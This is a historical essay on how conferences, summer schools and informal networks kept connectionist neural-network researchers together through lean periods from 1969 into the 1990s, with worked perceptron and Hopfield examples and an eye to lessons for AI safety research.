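# How conferences, summer schools and informal networks held connectionist researchers together, and what AI safety research could use in a slump

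## Who the connectionists were and why a small field needs places to meet

Connectionism is the study of learning and thought through networks of simple connected units. Its supporters, the connectionists, built computer models loosely based on nerve cells, and their methods are central to today's AI systems. For much of the period from 1969 to 2012, though, they were a minority in artificial intelligence, and often unfashionable. They kept in touch through private workshops, summer schools, a conference, mailing lists and, towards the end of that period, a small funded network in Canada. Those meetings may have helped the field eventually succeed, but this is hard to establish. Whether they did matters in practice for AI safety research, the work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, because that field could also lose its money, jobs and outside interest for some years.

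### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a system of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets its strength, and the network learns by adjusting these weights. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised a learning procedure for such units, which he called the perceptron. It ran on a five-ton computer the size of a room. After 50 trials the machine could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, according to a profile of three later connectionists by the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research. The philosopher Istvan Berkeley (1997) explains in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* that Rosenblatt's procedure changed the weights only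 when the machine made a mistake.

A toy version has a single unit with two inputs. The left input is 1 when the card has a mark on the left, and the right input is 1 when the mark is on the right. The unit should switch on only for left-marked cards. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the weights start at 0.2 (left) and 0.6 (right), and each mistake changes the active input's weight by 0.2 in the direction that reduces the error.

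| Card shown | Total | Unit | Correct? | Weights afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | off | no | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Right | 0.6 | on | no | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Left | 0.4 | off | no | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Right | 0.4 | off | yes | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Left | 0.6 | on | yes | 0.6, 0.4 |

After three mistakes the unit gets both cards right and the weights stop changing. Everything it has learned is in those two weights, and nobody has written down a rule about left and right. Rosenblatt proved in 1962 that if any set of weights gives the right answers, this kind of procedure will reach such a set after a finite number of steps.

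But for some tasks no such weights exist. Suppose the unit should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on (logicians call this "exclusive or"). Each weight must then exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold can't be below zero, or the unit would switch on with no input. Both weights are therefore positive, and their sum also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units between input and output solves this problem, but in the 1960s researchers only had learning rules for networks with one layer of adjustable connections. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in *Nature* in 1986 after several others had explored related ideas, trains a many-layered network by passing error signals backwards from the output to adjust each connection.

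### *Perceptrons* and the two lean periods

Most AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s instead took the symbolic approach. They treated thinking as something like a computer program, an ordered list of rules that turns symbols into other symbols. To form the past tense of an English verb, for instance, a program might add "d" if the verb ends in "e" and "ed" otherwise. A connectionist would show a network many verbs with their past tenses and let training adjust its weights.

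In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's perceptrons could and couldn't compute. They showed that the machines couldn't tell whether an odd or even number of inputs was on (parity, whose smallest case is "exclusive or") or whether a figure was all one piece (connectedness). They also guessed, in what they called an "intuitive" judgement, that adding layers would not help much. Work on neural networks shrank soon afterwards, and the book became the usual explanation for the decline.

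Berkeley thinks that explanation is too neat, and his evidence is fairly persuasive. Symbolic programs were impressive at the time. STUDENT, for example, solved algebra word problems typed in restricted English, and network researchers had nothing to match it. Minsky built a learning machine on connectionist lines in 1951, wrote his doctoral dissertation on neural nets, and was still proving theorems about them in 1972, so he was not an outsider bent on destroying a rival. Berkeley dates much of the hostility between the two camps to the 1980s, and holds the connectionists who told the story of their own persecution partly responsible for it. Any history told mostly by survivors may be biased in the same way.

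Neural network research was out of favour twice, roughly from 1969 to 1982 and again from about 1995 to 2006. A few people, including James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg, still published on networks throughout the 1970s. By the early 1980s learning rules for multi-layered networks were appearing, and in 1982 Hinton went back to the University of California, San Diego, for six months to plan a book with Rumelhart and James McClelland. *Parallel Distributed Processing* came out in two volumes in 1986 and drew many people to the field. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote in 1988 that meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to resemble "connectionist pep rallies".

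The boom ran into practical limits because the computers of the 1980s were too slow for large networks, and small networks trained on small datasets did not do well enough on realistic problems. "We thought it would solve everything," Hinton told the Golden Goose Award, referring to backpropagation. He and others went looking for different algorithms. It took until 2012 for Hinton and two students, using fast graphics processors and a great deal of data, to cut the error rate on an image-recognition task to 15 percent, when other systems were at 25.

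The first connectionist summer school took place in 1986, and NIPS, the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987. Both started during the boom, after the first lean period, so neither could have helped anyone through it. Any help they gave a field in decline came after 1995. The summer schools had stopped by then, so they could help only through the people they had already trained. The hardware explanation also limits how much credit the meetings can get, because a conference can at most keep enough competent people working on an idea until faster processors arrive.

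### Invisible colleges

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, gave the best-known explanation of why scientists need to meet when they can read each other's papers. He described the "invisible college", an informal network of researchers at different institutions who exchange results, drafts, students and judgements. He borrowed the phrase from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle and gave it a wider meaning, as Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield explain in their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*.

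Price put the upper limit at about a hundred members, the most he thought personal relationships could handle. In his description, quoted in *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012), members send each other papers before publication, and even early drafts of those papers. They travel a circuit of institutions, research centres and summer schools, so that over a few years all the important members have worked with one another. They are more loyal to the group than to the universities that employ them.

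Price was thinking of rich, fast-growing sciences in which nobody could keep up with the literature. Connectionists in a lean period had nearly the opposite problem. There were few of them, spread across departments of psychology, physics, engineering and computer science, often with no colleague nearby who was interested in their work. Price's mechanism might still apply to them, perhaps more strongly, but he didn't show that it does.

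The sociologist Diana Crane tested whether such groups exist. For *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969) she sent a questionnaire to researchers who had all published on one problem, the spread of agricultural innovations among farmers, and asked whom they had dealt with or learned from: collaborators, thesis supervisors, informal contacts, influences. The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011) gives her breakdown of the authors:

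- 8 had published more than ten papers on the problem, and all of them were still working on it.
- 11 had published between four and ten and were still working on it, and another 9 with that many had left.
- 33 had published fewer than four and were still working on it.
- 86 had published fewer than four and had left.

So of 147 people nearly two-thirds had gone, and 19 made up the productive part that remained.

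Crane then looked at who was tied to whom. She arranged the answers in a grid, with the people choosing along one side and the people they chose along the other. Multiplying the grid by itself shows which people are linked through one intermediary, multiplying again shows links through two, and so on. The eight most productive researchers were at the center. A tie to even one of them was enough to bring a less productive scientist into one large network of influence and communication. Scientists outside this network had few ties.

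The group did have ties to outsiders, however. Respondents named them about as often as they named people who had published on the problem (51 percent against 49). But the mentions of outsiders were spread across many people, and only one outsider received more than ten.

In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Crane argued that personal contact speeds up a field. She used surveys and citations to compare 221 authors in rural sociology with 102 in mathematics. Information Matters' *Prosopography for Mapping Science and Visibilizing Invisible Colleges Part 2* (2021) identifies the mathematicians' subject as finite group theory. Crane thought that publications follow an S-shaped curve where researchers have a network, starting slowly, climbing steeply and then levelling off, but grow only steadily where researchers have little contact.

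This larger claim is much shakier than the finding about the core. In a review quoted in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom pointed out that straight lines or plain exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs equally well. He also suspected that the weakly connected fields might simply be very young or very old, which would make their lack of contact a symptom of their state and not its cause. Chubin also questions the core itself, because anyone who counts every author with a single paper on a topic as a member will find a large periphery, largely because of how they counted. Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Crane called her model "highly speculative" and said that her data had been very limited and came from a single point in time, even though the model was about change. She judged, however, that later studies had mostly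 borne out her ideas.

In at least some specialties, a handful of people hold the network together and most of the others stay only briefly. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) reports that about a third of the innovations in one area of sociology appeared when only 5 percent of its eventual authors had published, which suggests that a field's few early members can matter out of proportion to their number. If a small field works like this, losing three or four central people could cut off many more. That is an inference, because none of this research followed a field through a collapse.

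### Five things a meeting or network can do

Saying that a meeting "held the field together" is too vague to check. Price's and Crane's work suggests several more specific functions, and a workshop or conference may serve one well and another not at all.

1. Passing on unpublished results. This is the activity Price described in most detail, and it is the easiest to document. The sign to look for is a researcher who used a method because they heard about it at the meeting, months or years before it was in print.

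2. Recruiting and training newcomers. Crane found that a few scientists in each area did much of the recruiting, often as thesis supervisors. With turnover like that among her rural sociologists, a field that stops recruiting will be gone fairly soon. What counts is how many newcomers were still working in the field several years later, and attendance figures don't measure that.

3. Judging quality. Price thought that approval from peers was one of the main things an invisible college gave its members. In an unpopular field the judgement of outsiders is not much use, since they may dismiss the good work along with the bad. Somebody who understands the work has to say which results are wrong.

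4. Providing somewhere to publish. Researchers need publications to get jobs, and general journals may not want papers on an approach that most of their referees consider dead. There is a danger here that Crane saw clearly. She distinguished invisible colleges, which stay open to outside ideas, from closed "schools", whose members accept a leader's system uncritically and, as Harvey quotes her, can start a journal of their own to escape criticism from other areas. She compared schools to religious sects, and her example was the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Connectionism had some of this about it in its boom years, when even a sympathetic historian of the field wrote of "converts". So a venue that solves the publishing problem can make the judging worse.

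5. Sustaining people's will to continue. A researcher whose department thinks the work is pointless may carry on for longer if thirty people elsewhere are waiting for the next result. This is plausible, and for a field in a slump it could be the most important of the five. It is also the one with the thinnest evidence. Neither Price nor Crane measured it, and the people who say that a meeting kept them going are by definition people who kept going. The 95 who left Crane's specialty might have had good meetings too.

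## Scattered groups and private workshops, 1969 to 1986

Researchers who built learning machines once had conferences to go to. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that a manager at the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for most of Rosenblatt's perceptron work, helped to organise three meetings on "self-organisation" between 1959 and 1962. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, remembered that in those years everyone with a mechanical theory of the mind knew everyone else's work and went to the same events. By about 1965 the symbolic researchers had formed their own field. Connectionists had almost no shared venue from then until about 1980, and most of the small workshops that brought them together again came after the recovery had started.

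### Who carried on

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, asked who was still working on neural networks in 1969 to answer *Perceptrons*. Two of the three American groups that had led the work had already left. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had run into trouble with its network machines in the mid-1960s and was applying its learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. A group at SRI, a research institute in California, gave up networks when the money for its Minos machine ran out in 1966, and its members moved into robotics, within symbolic AI.

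That left Rosenblatt at Cornell, where he was building Tobermory, a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak, and whose parts filled a large room. He couldn't get the money he wanted for it. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Most researchers had already left the field when Minsky and Papert's book came out, which fits Berkeley's doubts about the usual story. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

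Some people went on doing much the same mathematics under another name. Widrow's rule adjusts a unit's weights step by step to reduce the error in its output. He first used it to train ADALINE, a black box about the size of a shoebox with knobs and switches, which Stanford Magazine's *trailblazer of computers that learn* describes as essentially a single neuron. An adaptive filter uses the same rule to keep correcting the weights on the last few samples of a signal, which is useful for cleaning up a noisy telephone line. Yann LeCun, later one of the best-known connectionists, says in Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that people "just changed the name". One branch became adaptive filters and another became statistical pattern recognition, which LeCun thinks sounded much more serious than perceptrons.

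LeCun was a child in the 1960s, so this is his reading of the literature. It also makes the move sound more like a disguise than it probably was. Widrow had practical reasons to leave, and the filters were successful, going into modems and later into mobile phones. The new names kept people employed and the methods in use, but did very little to keep anyone in contact with the remaining connectionists.

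How complete was the abandonment, then? Minsky said in 1981 that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on perceptrons. If he meant neural networks in general, he was wrong. Olazaran lists researchers who worked on networks or close relatives of them during the 1970s:

- in Europe, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander;
- in the United States, Michael Arbib, Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper;
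- in Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari.

He says the list isn't exhaustive. Others built on the work of several of these people. Von der Malsburg and Willshaw, for example, modelled how nerve fibres from one sheet of cells could find the right places on another, and in 1982 Kohonen drew on their idea for a well-known learning algorithm.

Connectionist research fared better in Europe than in America. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council, and he gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. But most of the European work belonged to neuroscience or psychology, so anyone looking for it under "artificial intelligence" would have missed it. Researchers had retreated from the claim that networks were a way to build intelligent machines.

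Von der Malsburg, Willshaw and Kohonen were all publishing in Europe around 1980, but LeCun missed them. He was an engineering student in France and spent his free Wednesday afternoons in a library looking for work on learning machines. The only recent publications he found were obscure Japanese ones. He concluded that Japan had "a separate ecosystem" of researchers who had kept going, and wrongly that the West had stopped. His mistake shows how hard it was to find the researchers still working in the field, even for someone who was trying.

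Estimates of the field's size are rough. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, whose counts Olazaran reports, built a database of 2,740 abstracts and estimated that the field had about 200 members in 1986, just before it grew rapidly. They also surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, and a quarter of them, about 175 people, had entered the field before 1984. The survey covered only people still in the field in 1990, so it doesn't measure how many had left. David Marr, for example, published network models of the brain between 1969 and 1971 and then moved to machine vision within symbolic AI.

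Olazaran concludes that connectionists survived the 1970s as individuals and not as a "position". They had no common programme and nobody to argue for one, so they couldn't challenge the accepted reading of *Perceptrons*, however good their separate results were. This seems right, and it limits what a meeting could have contributed, since the ideas and a fair number of the people lasted through the first lean period without one.

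### Grossberg and the journals

Grossberg's editorial *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010) gives the fullest account of what this was like. He started in 1957, as a 17-year-old student at Dartmouth College, with a puzzle about how people learn lists. They remember the beginning and the end better than the middle, so later items must affect how well they learn earlier ones. He found he could explain this with a network whose activity changed quickly and whose weights changed slowly. No psychology department was doing anything similar, so he took his doctorate in mathematics. One of the best programmers at Stanford's computation centre tried to simulate his networks, but the computers weren't powerful enough, so Grossberg proved theorems about the networks instead.

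When he then tried to publish, the editors of *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* routinely returned his articles without review, saying that they did not publish "that sort of thing". He wrote back that it made little sense to print data and refuse the papers that could explain them. He describes feeling "quite alone" and doubts he would have withstood the pressure if he hadn't been first in his class for years, at a time when the United States was spending heavily on student fellowships.

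Grossberg's account needs to be read with care, because he was writing about his own part in founding the field more than four decades after he began. James Bower, a neurobiologist who helped to organise the first NIPS, recalled in a mailing-list post, *Re: "Experienced" history of Neural Networks* (2024), that claims of precedence were common even in the 1980s, and joked about a club of people who got emails from Grossberg asserting his own precedence. (Bower's post dates Hopfield's famous paper a year too early.) Grossberg also wasn't shut out entirely. He was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and published a good deal in those years. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, cited his papers in 1970 as a promising line of work.

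Still, the point about journals is specific and believable. Editors who reject a paper on sight give its author no technical criticism, so an isolated researcher loses the chance both to publish and to find out what is wrong with the work. Grossberg mentions fellowships and his own conviction as what kept him going, but no meetings.

From 1980 he helped to organise meetings, often with his colleague Gail Carpenter. They attached these meetings to the conferences of established bodies such as the American Mathematical Society and the Psychonomic Society, with money from the Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation. This was an inexpensive way for a small group to start, because it could rely on the host's reputation and on people who were already attending, and didn't have to draw a large enough audience by itself.

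Two years later Boston University gave Grossberg a permanent centre, which trained postdoctoral researchers in neural networks. He came to think that postdoctoral training was too late, because even very able people couldn't learn the necessary psychology, biology and mathematics after a doctorate in only one of them.

### San Diego

The group that mattered most for AI was at the University of California, San Diego. It began when Don Norman, a senior cognitive scientist there, got money from the Sloan Foundation to bring in junior researchers from several disciplines. Norman's programme at first rejected Hinton's application. The Golden Goose Award reports that he later accepted a position elsewhere and, within two hours, got a call from San Diego offering him a place. He took it and stayed from 1978 to 1980.

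Rumelhart and McClelland were already in San Diego. They had discovered over coffee that they were both trying to model how a word helps people recognise its letters. Neither had spent the lean years defending neural networks. Rumelhart told Olazaran that in the late 1960s and early 1970s he had taught from *Perceptrons* and from Minsky's collection on symbolic methods, and had followed the symbolic book in his own research. He switched to neural networks because the symbolic models couldn't cope with context, errors and missing information. Two of the three leaders of the revival had therefore started in the dominant symbolic approach and left it because of its failures.

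In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small, informal meeting in La Jolla. Anderson told Olazaran that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". Rumelhart gave much the same reason, saying that Fukushima, Amari, Grossberg, Kohonen and others were working in isolation and that AI researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists hardly noticed them.

The meeting led to a book, Hinton and Anderson's *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* (1981). An associative memory can recall a whole item when given part of it. The book's models store each memory in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. The contributors included Anderson, Kohonen, Willshaw, Terrence Sejnowski and Jerome Feldman, but the editors added a few chapters after the meeting, so some contributors may not have attended.

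Feldman came from conventional computer science, and he recalled that the San Diego group had been a little reluctant to invite him because of it. He and another contributor, Scott Fahlman, worked on semantic networks, a symbolic technique in which each node stands for a concept such as "elephant" and links tie it to related concepts. If the elephant node fails, the network loses that concept. Hinton suggested in his chapter keeping the diagram but having each node stand for a pattern of activity across many units. The same units would represent other concepts with other patterns, so no single unit would matter much. Symbolic researchers could follow this without first agreeing that symbols were a mistake.

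A reviewer quoted by the publisher credits the book with launching the neural network paradigm in AI and cognitive psychology. Feldman dated the movement's start later than the 1979 La Jolla meeting, which he said "sort of brought a bunch of people together". In his view, the movement formed in the four or so small meetings that followed, about one a year from 1981 to 1984. He called them very tough but intellectually supportive, and compared the participants to a revolutionary cell. He is a better judge than the reviewer because he attended La Jolla and the later meetings, but his account is also that of an insider and a survivor.

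The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) Research Group was at the centre of these meetings. Rumelhart dated its start to 1981, while the Golden Goose Award dates it to 1982, the year of Hinton's return visit. Olazaran lists 16 members, including psychologists, a linguist, computer scientists, and Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had become interested in vision. The wider gatherings were yearly, but it is less clear how often the group itself met. In 1982 its three leaders worked together in one place for months, agreed on the first three chapters of what became *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and wrote one each. The Office of Naval Research and a private foundation paid for much of the work.

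The book took another four years. In 1985 Hinton decided that a different model, the Boltzmann machine, was the future, and dropped out as an editor. He later said, "That was a big mistake."

Cognitive scientists were passing around preprints of both volumes before publication, in the academic year 1984–85, as the psychologist Keith Holyoak (2012) remembers in *PSPDP Bulletin Board*. Price described invisible colleges circulating work in this way, and these preprints reached readers well beyond the group. In autumn 1984 McClelland moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell, Herbert Simon and other leading symbolic researchers worked. Holyoak and Walter Schneider organised a two-hour seminar there on 12 April 1985 to compare the two approaches, and for a week and a half beforehand people from both camps argued on an online forum. One seminar isn't much evidence, but it suggests that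 the PDP researchers, unlike Crane's closed "schools", were willing to take criticism from people who knew the rival approach well.

A group could also ask for money in a way that Rosenblatt could not on his own. According to a report that Olazaran quotes, a team led by Rumelhart and McClelland told the Pentagon's research agency in 1986 that their field had been seriously underfunded for at least a decade, and got a favourable reception.

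The La Jolla workshop probably deserves some of the credit for this. It took place during the lean period, before the best-known results, and put people in touch who had been working separately. But Hinton, Rumelhart and McClelland were already in the same town because Norman had the money to appoint a visitor. They would still have met without the workshop, but they might not have if Hinton hadn't got the visiting post, which he very nearly didn't.

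### Hopfield and the physicists

A second group of newcomers came from physics. John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist at Caltech who had moved into molecular biology, was invited in the late 1970s to speak at a series of neuroscience meetings at MIT. He told Olazaran that he heard "marvellous problems" there and saw a desperate need for theory, and he kept going back for some years. These meetings, which connectionists hadn't organised, are about the clearest case in the period of a meeting changing the direction of the field.

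In 1982 Hopfield published a network in which every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. For example, a network of three units, each either +1 or −1, can store the pattern +1, +1, −1. The weight between two units is +1 if they match in this pattern and −1 if they differ. If the network starts with the second unit wrong, at +1, −1, −1, the first and third units each receive a total of zero and stay as they are. The second unit receives 1 × 1 from the first and −1 × −1 from the third. The total is 2, which is positive, so the second unit switches to +1 and the network recovers the pattern.

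Hopfield showed that each such switch lowers a quantity he called the network's energy (from +1 to −3 in this example). The energy can't fall for ever, so the network must settle, and the stored memories are the low-energy states it settles into. A network of 100 units can hold about 15 patterns. Physicists already knew the mathematics, because it describes how the tiny magnets in certain materials line up.

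The idea wasn't entirely new, since associative memories went back to the 1950s and Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated a technical report in 1981 with a similar result about energy. But Hopfield was a well-known physicist, and he thought other physicists read his paper for that reason and would have ignored it from somebody else. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who was active in the field, estimated that by early 1986 Hopfield or his first converts had brought in about a third of the people working on neural networks. One recruit, a Bell Labs engineer, had tinkered with electronic amplifiers for years. At an in-house day in Hopfield's honour, he saw diagrams of the same circuits with the amplifiers relabelled as neurons. "I was hooked," he wrote in Fair Observer, and within three years he was a student on Hopfield's new programme at Caltech.

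Olazaran insists that the physicists came because of the new results and did not cause them, and the order of events supports him. Growing attendance at meetings in these years is therefore a poor guide to what the meetings achieved, since an exciting new model will attract people anyway.

### From Caltech to Snowbird

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, then a young electrical engineer at Caltech, organised a workshop to explore what the Hopfield model could do, and 75 people came. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* dates it to 1982, shortly after Hopfield's paper, and seems to place Abu-Mostafa on the faculty already. He joined the faculty after finishing his doctorate in 1983, so one of these details is presumably slightly wrong. Two more years of small gatherings followed.

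A different circle organised the next meeting. In 1983 Hecht-Nielsen, David Hestenes and Peter Killeen held a tutorial conference in Scottsdale, Arizona, with money from the Air Force, the Navy and Arizona State University. Grossberg lectured every morning for a week, connecting the subjects that other modellers would speak about in the afternoons. Around 50 people attended. Grossberg says this was a large meeting for the time, which is odd if Caltech had drawn 75 a year earlier. Either the Caltech date or its attendance is wrong, or the two circles knew little about each other. The last possibility is quite believable, since Anderson had found the field so scattered only four years before.

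Accounts of the meeting in Santa Barbara, California, conflict more seriously. Fesenmaier, relying on Abu-Mostafa, says that his former adviser Demetri Psaltis and Bell Labs hosted about 150 scientists there in 1986. Olazaran says that the meeting took place in 1985 and had 60 participants. His source is the preface to *Neural networks for computing* (1986), which John Denker edited as the proceedings of the following year's meeting, held at the ski resort of Snowbird, Utah, from 13 to 16 April 1986. Denker wrote there that the organisers had prepared for two and a half times as many people as the year before, and that even this wasn't enough. If 60 people attended in 1985, the organisers prepared for 150, and about 160 came.

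Denker wrote within months of the events and Abu-Mostafa recalled them almost 40 years later, so the Santa Barbara meeting should be dated to 1985, with 60 people attending. The date and attendance in Fesenmaier's article match Snowbird almost exactly, so somebody probably confused the two meetings. A second Santa Barbara meeting in 1986 would also explain the figures, but it would have had to match Snowbird in year and size, and Denker would have had to leave it out of the comparison.

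| Date | Place | Organisers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | La Jolla | Hinton and Anderson | a small group |
| 1982 or soon after | Caltech | Abu-Mostafa | 75 |
| 1983 | Scottsdale | Hecht-Nielsen, Hestenes and Killeen | about 50 |
| 1985 | Santa Barbara | Psaltis with Bell Labs | 60 |
| April 1986 | Snowbird | Caltech and Bell Labs | about 160 |

Olazaran says the American Institute of Physics organised the last two. The institute published the Snowbird proceedings, so it may have been closer to a sponsor.

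Accounts also differ on which meeting gave rise to NIPS. Fesenmaier and Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks* trace the conference to Abu-Mostafa's workshop. Wikipedia's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* says researchers first proposed it at Snowbird in 1986, as an open counterpart to that closed meeting. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who went to Snowbird in 1988, also writes in The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE* that NIPS evolved from Snowbird.

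These stories are compatible if the Caltech workshop and the Santa Barbara and Snowbird meetings were a single series, and there are good reasons to think they were. Denker treated Santa Barbara as the previous year's event, and people from Caltech and Bell Labs were involved in both meetings. Abu-Mostafa then became programme chairman of the first NIPS. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs, who had helped to build a chip with 22 of Hopfield's units, was the conference's link to the physicists. Abu-Mostafa's page about the conference, Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, lists the organisers but doesn't name a parent meeting.

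A document from 1986 firmly establishes the link from the Santa Barbara meeting to Snowbird. There is also strong evidence that those meetings and NIPS had participants in common. Somebody probably proposed NIPS at Snowbird, though the evidence for this is later and second-hand. Caltech's claim that it all began with 75 people at Caltech leaves out the meetings at Scottsdale and La Jolla, whose participants also went on to build the field. Snowbird continued as a separate, closed meeting after NIPS began.

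### Getting into Snowbird

Snowbird in 1986 was invitation-only, but it was a bit more open than a gathering of friends. Denker wrote that the organisers couldn't admit "all the worthy applicants", so people could ask to come, and the organisers chose among them. They seem to have turned away people they wanted because they didn't have room.

Widrow had been working on adaptive filters for about 20 years when he heard about the meeting and decided to go. One speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody knew he was in the audience until he raised his hand and introduced himself, and then everybody wanted to hear about the old days. He told Olazaran that it was like a family reunion with people he had never met. He went home certain that he had to return to neural networks, and two years later he was directing a large study of the subject for the Pentagon.

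One of the field's founders returned to it because of a meeting that lasted a few days at a ski resort. His early papers had been in libraries all along, but no journal had drawn him back.

Because the audience was selected, speakers also didn't have to justify the whole field every time they spoke. Zador remembers that elsewhere in the late 1980s, experimenters kept asking computational neuroscientists what use theory was. At Snowbird, participants could start from a shared interest in what networks of simple units could compute, and many of the best discussions continued on the chair lifts.

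The friendliness made it easier for bad ideas to go unchallenged. Widrow noticed that some of the papers at Snowbird made sense and others didn't, and that nobody was being terribly critical. He liked this, after the hostility of the 1960s. But a closed meeting of supporters is one of the few places where knowledgeable people will listen to a bad idea and criticize it firmly, and on his account the criticism was mostly missing at Snowbird. Feldman's smaller gatherings were more critical, if his memory of them as "very tough" is fair. With 160 people, Snowbird was also well over Price's limit for an invisible college, so many participants must have been unable to judge one another's work from long acquaintance.

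It is unclear how many people didn't get in, or what the organisers meant by "worthy". The core group that Zador met two years later had mostly trained in physics, computer science and engineering. Psychologists and neuroscientists, who had kept a good part of the subject alive through the 1970s, may have found it harder to get a place or may not have heard about the meeting. Selection by a few organisers is hardest on people whom nobody in the network knows yet. These are mostly students, especially ones like LeCun, whose official supervisor in France didn't work on neural networks.

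## The Connectionist Models Summer Schools, 1986 to 1993

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted the first of four summer schools for connectionist graduate students in 1986, the same year as the Snowbird meeting. Touretzky, Elman and colleagues (1991) recall in *Connectionist Models*, the proceedings of the third school, that one goal was to help promising students whose universities had few people working on neural networks. The series ended in 1993, so all four schools took place during the boom.

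### Places, money and admission

The organisers' calls for applications to the 1988 and 1993 schools survive. Records of the 1990 school are less complete, and there is very little on the 1986 school beyond people's memories.

| | 1986 | 1988 | 1990 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | University of California, San Diego | University of Colorado, Boulder |
| Length | unknown | 10 days in June | unknown | 13 days in June and July |
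| Organisers | unclear, but Hinton invited at least one student | David Touretzky, advised by Hinton and Sejnowski | Jeffrey Elman, advised by Hinton, Sejnowski and Touretzky | Elman, Michael Mozer, Paul Smolensky, Touretzky and Andreas Weigend |
| Sponsors | unknown | Sloan Foundation, the Air Force's research office and an AI society, the AAAI | the university, the Office of Naval Research and two private foundations | the AAAI and Siemens |
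| Students | unknown | 50 planned | unclear | about 50 planned |
| Listed teachers | unknown | 18 | 26 | 17 |

The documents name the sponsors but not the amounts they gave, and are clearer about what students paid. In February 1988, the emailed newsletter Neuron Digest (1988) carried a call in which Touretzky offered free tuition and dormitory rooms. Students paid for their meals and travel, though he said he might have a little money to help with fares. Tuition was free again in 1993, and room and board for nearly two weeks cost about $300, which the organisers hoped to cover for everyone they accepted (Neuron Digest, 1993).

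Touretzky admitted only graduate students who were already doing research on neural networks, and turned away anyone who had finished a doctorate. Applicants sent a curriculum vitae and one paper, technical report or research proposal. In 1993 the organisers also asked for a statement of purpose, a list of relevant courses with grades, and two letters of recommendation.

Fifty was a large number for this field. Rappa and Debackere put its membership at about 200 in 1986, although it had grown a lot by 1988. In the two years with known numbers, the schools had about one teacher for every three students. Seven people (Barto, Hinton, McClelland, Rumelhart, Sejnowski, Smolensky and Touretzky) are on the faculty lists for 1988, 1990 and 1993. In Crane's study, a tie to one central researcher was enough to connect someone to the main network. A student at any of these schools could expect to spend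 more than a week with most of the people at the centre of connectionism, if the advertised teachers turned up.

### What the students did

The 1993 organisers planned daily lectures and tutorials, with informal workshops and small discussion groups around them, though no hour-by-hour timetable is available. The 1988 programme had sessions on learning, theory, speech, language, brain structure and brain-like computer chips, and students could present their own work informally. After the 1988 school, its organisers learned that students had also been holding extra sessions in their rooms after dinner, sometimes until well past midnight.

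The schools changed as the field grew. The 1986 students were "in a sense pioneers", as Touretzky and colleagues put it, because neural networks were not yet fashionable. By 1988 there were three neural network conferences in the United States and half a dozen workshops, and students arrived knowing more. By 1990 they were so advanced that the school felt more like a workshop than a course. The teachers enjoyed this, but it may have been less good for the isolated beginners the first school had hoped to help.

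The "list of accepted students" in the 1990 proceedings probably names the people who wrote the papers rather than the students who attended, since its 65 names include Hinton, Rumelhart and four other members of the faculty. Fifteen of the other 59 gave one of the organisers' three universities as their address. The rest came from further afield, including Aarhus, Braunschweig, Sussex and a Navy research centre. On this rough evidence, the school was still reaching people outside the main centres.

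The 1986 school seems to have published no proceedings. *Proceedings of the 1988 Connectionist Models Summer School* (eds. Hinton, Sejnowski and Touretzky, 1989) runs to 527 pages. The 1990 volume has 40 papers, and the largest group, with nine, is about modelling human thought and handling symbols. Others cover speech, vision, the mathematics of learning, simulated evolution and chip design.

One of the 40 papers, by Conrad Galland, from Toronto's physics department, and Hinton, gives an idea of the technical level. It is about a version of the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns by running twice on each example. In the first run the output units are held fixed at the correct answer, and in the second they are free to change. For each pair of connected units, the learning rule multiplies their activities in each run and subtracts the second product from the first. If the activities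 are 0.8 and 0.5 in the first run and 0.6 and 0.5 in the second, the difference is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the weight between the units goes up slightly.

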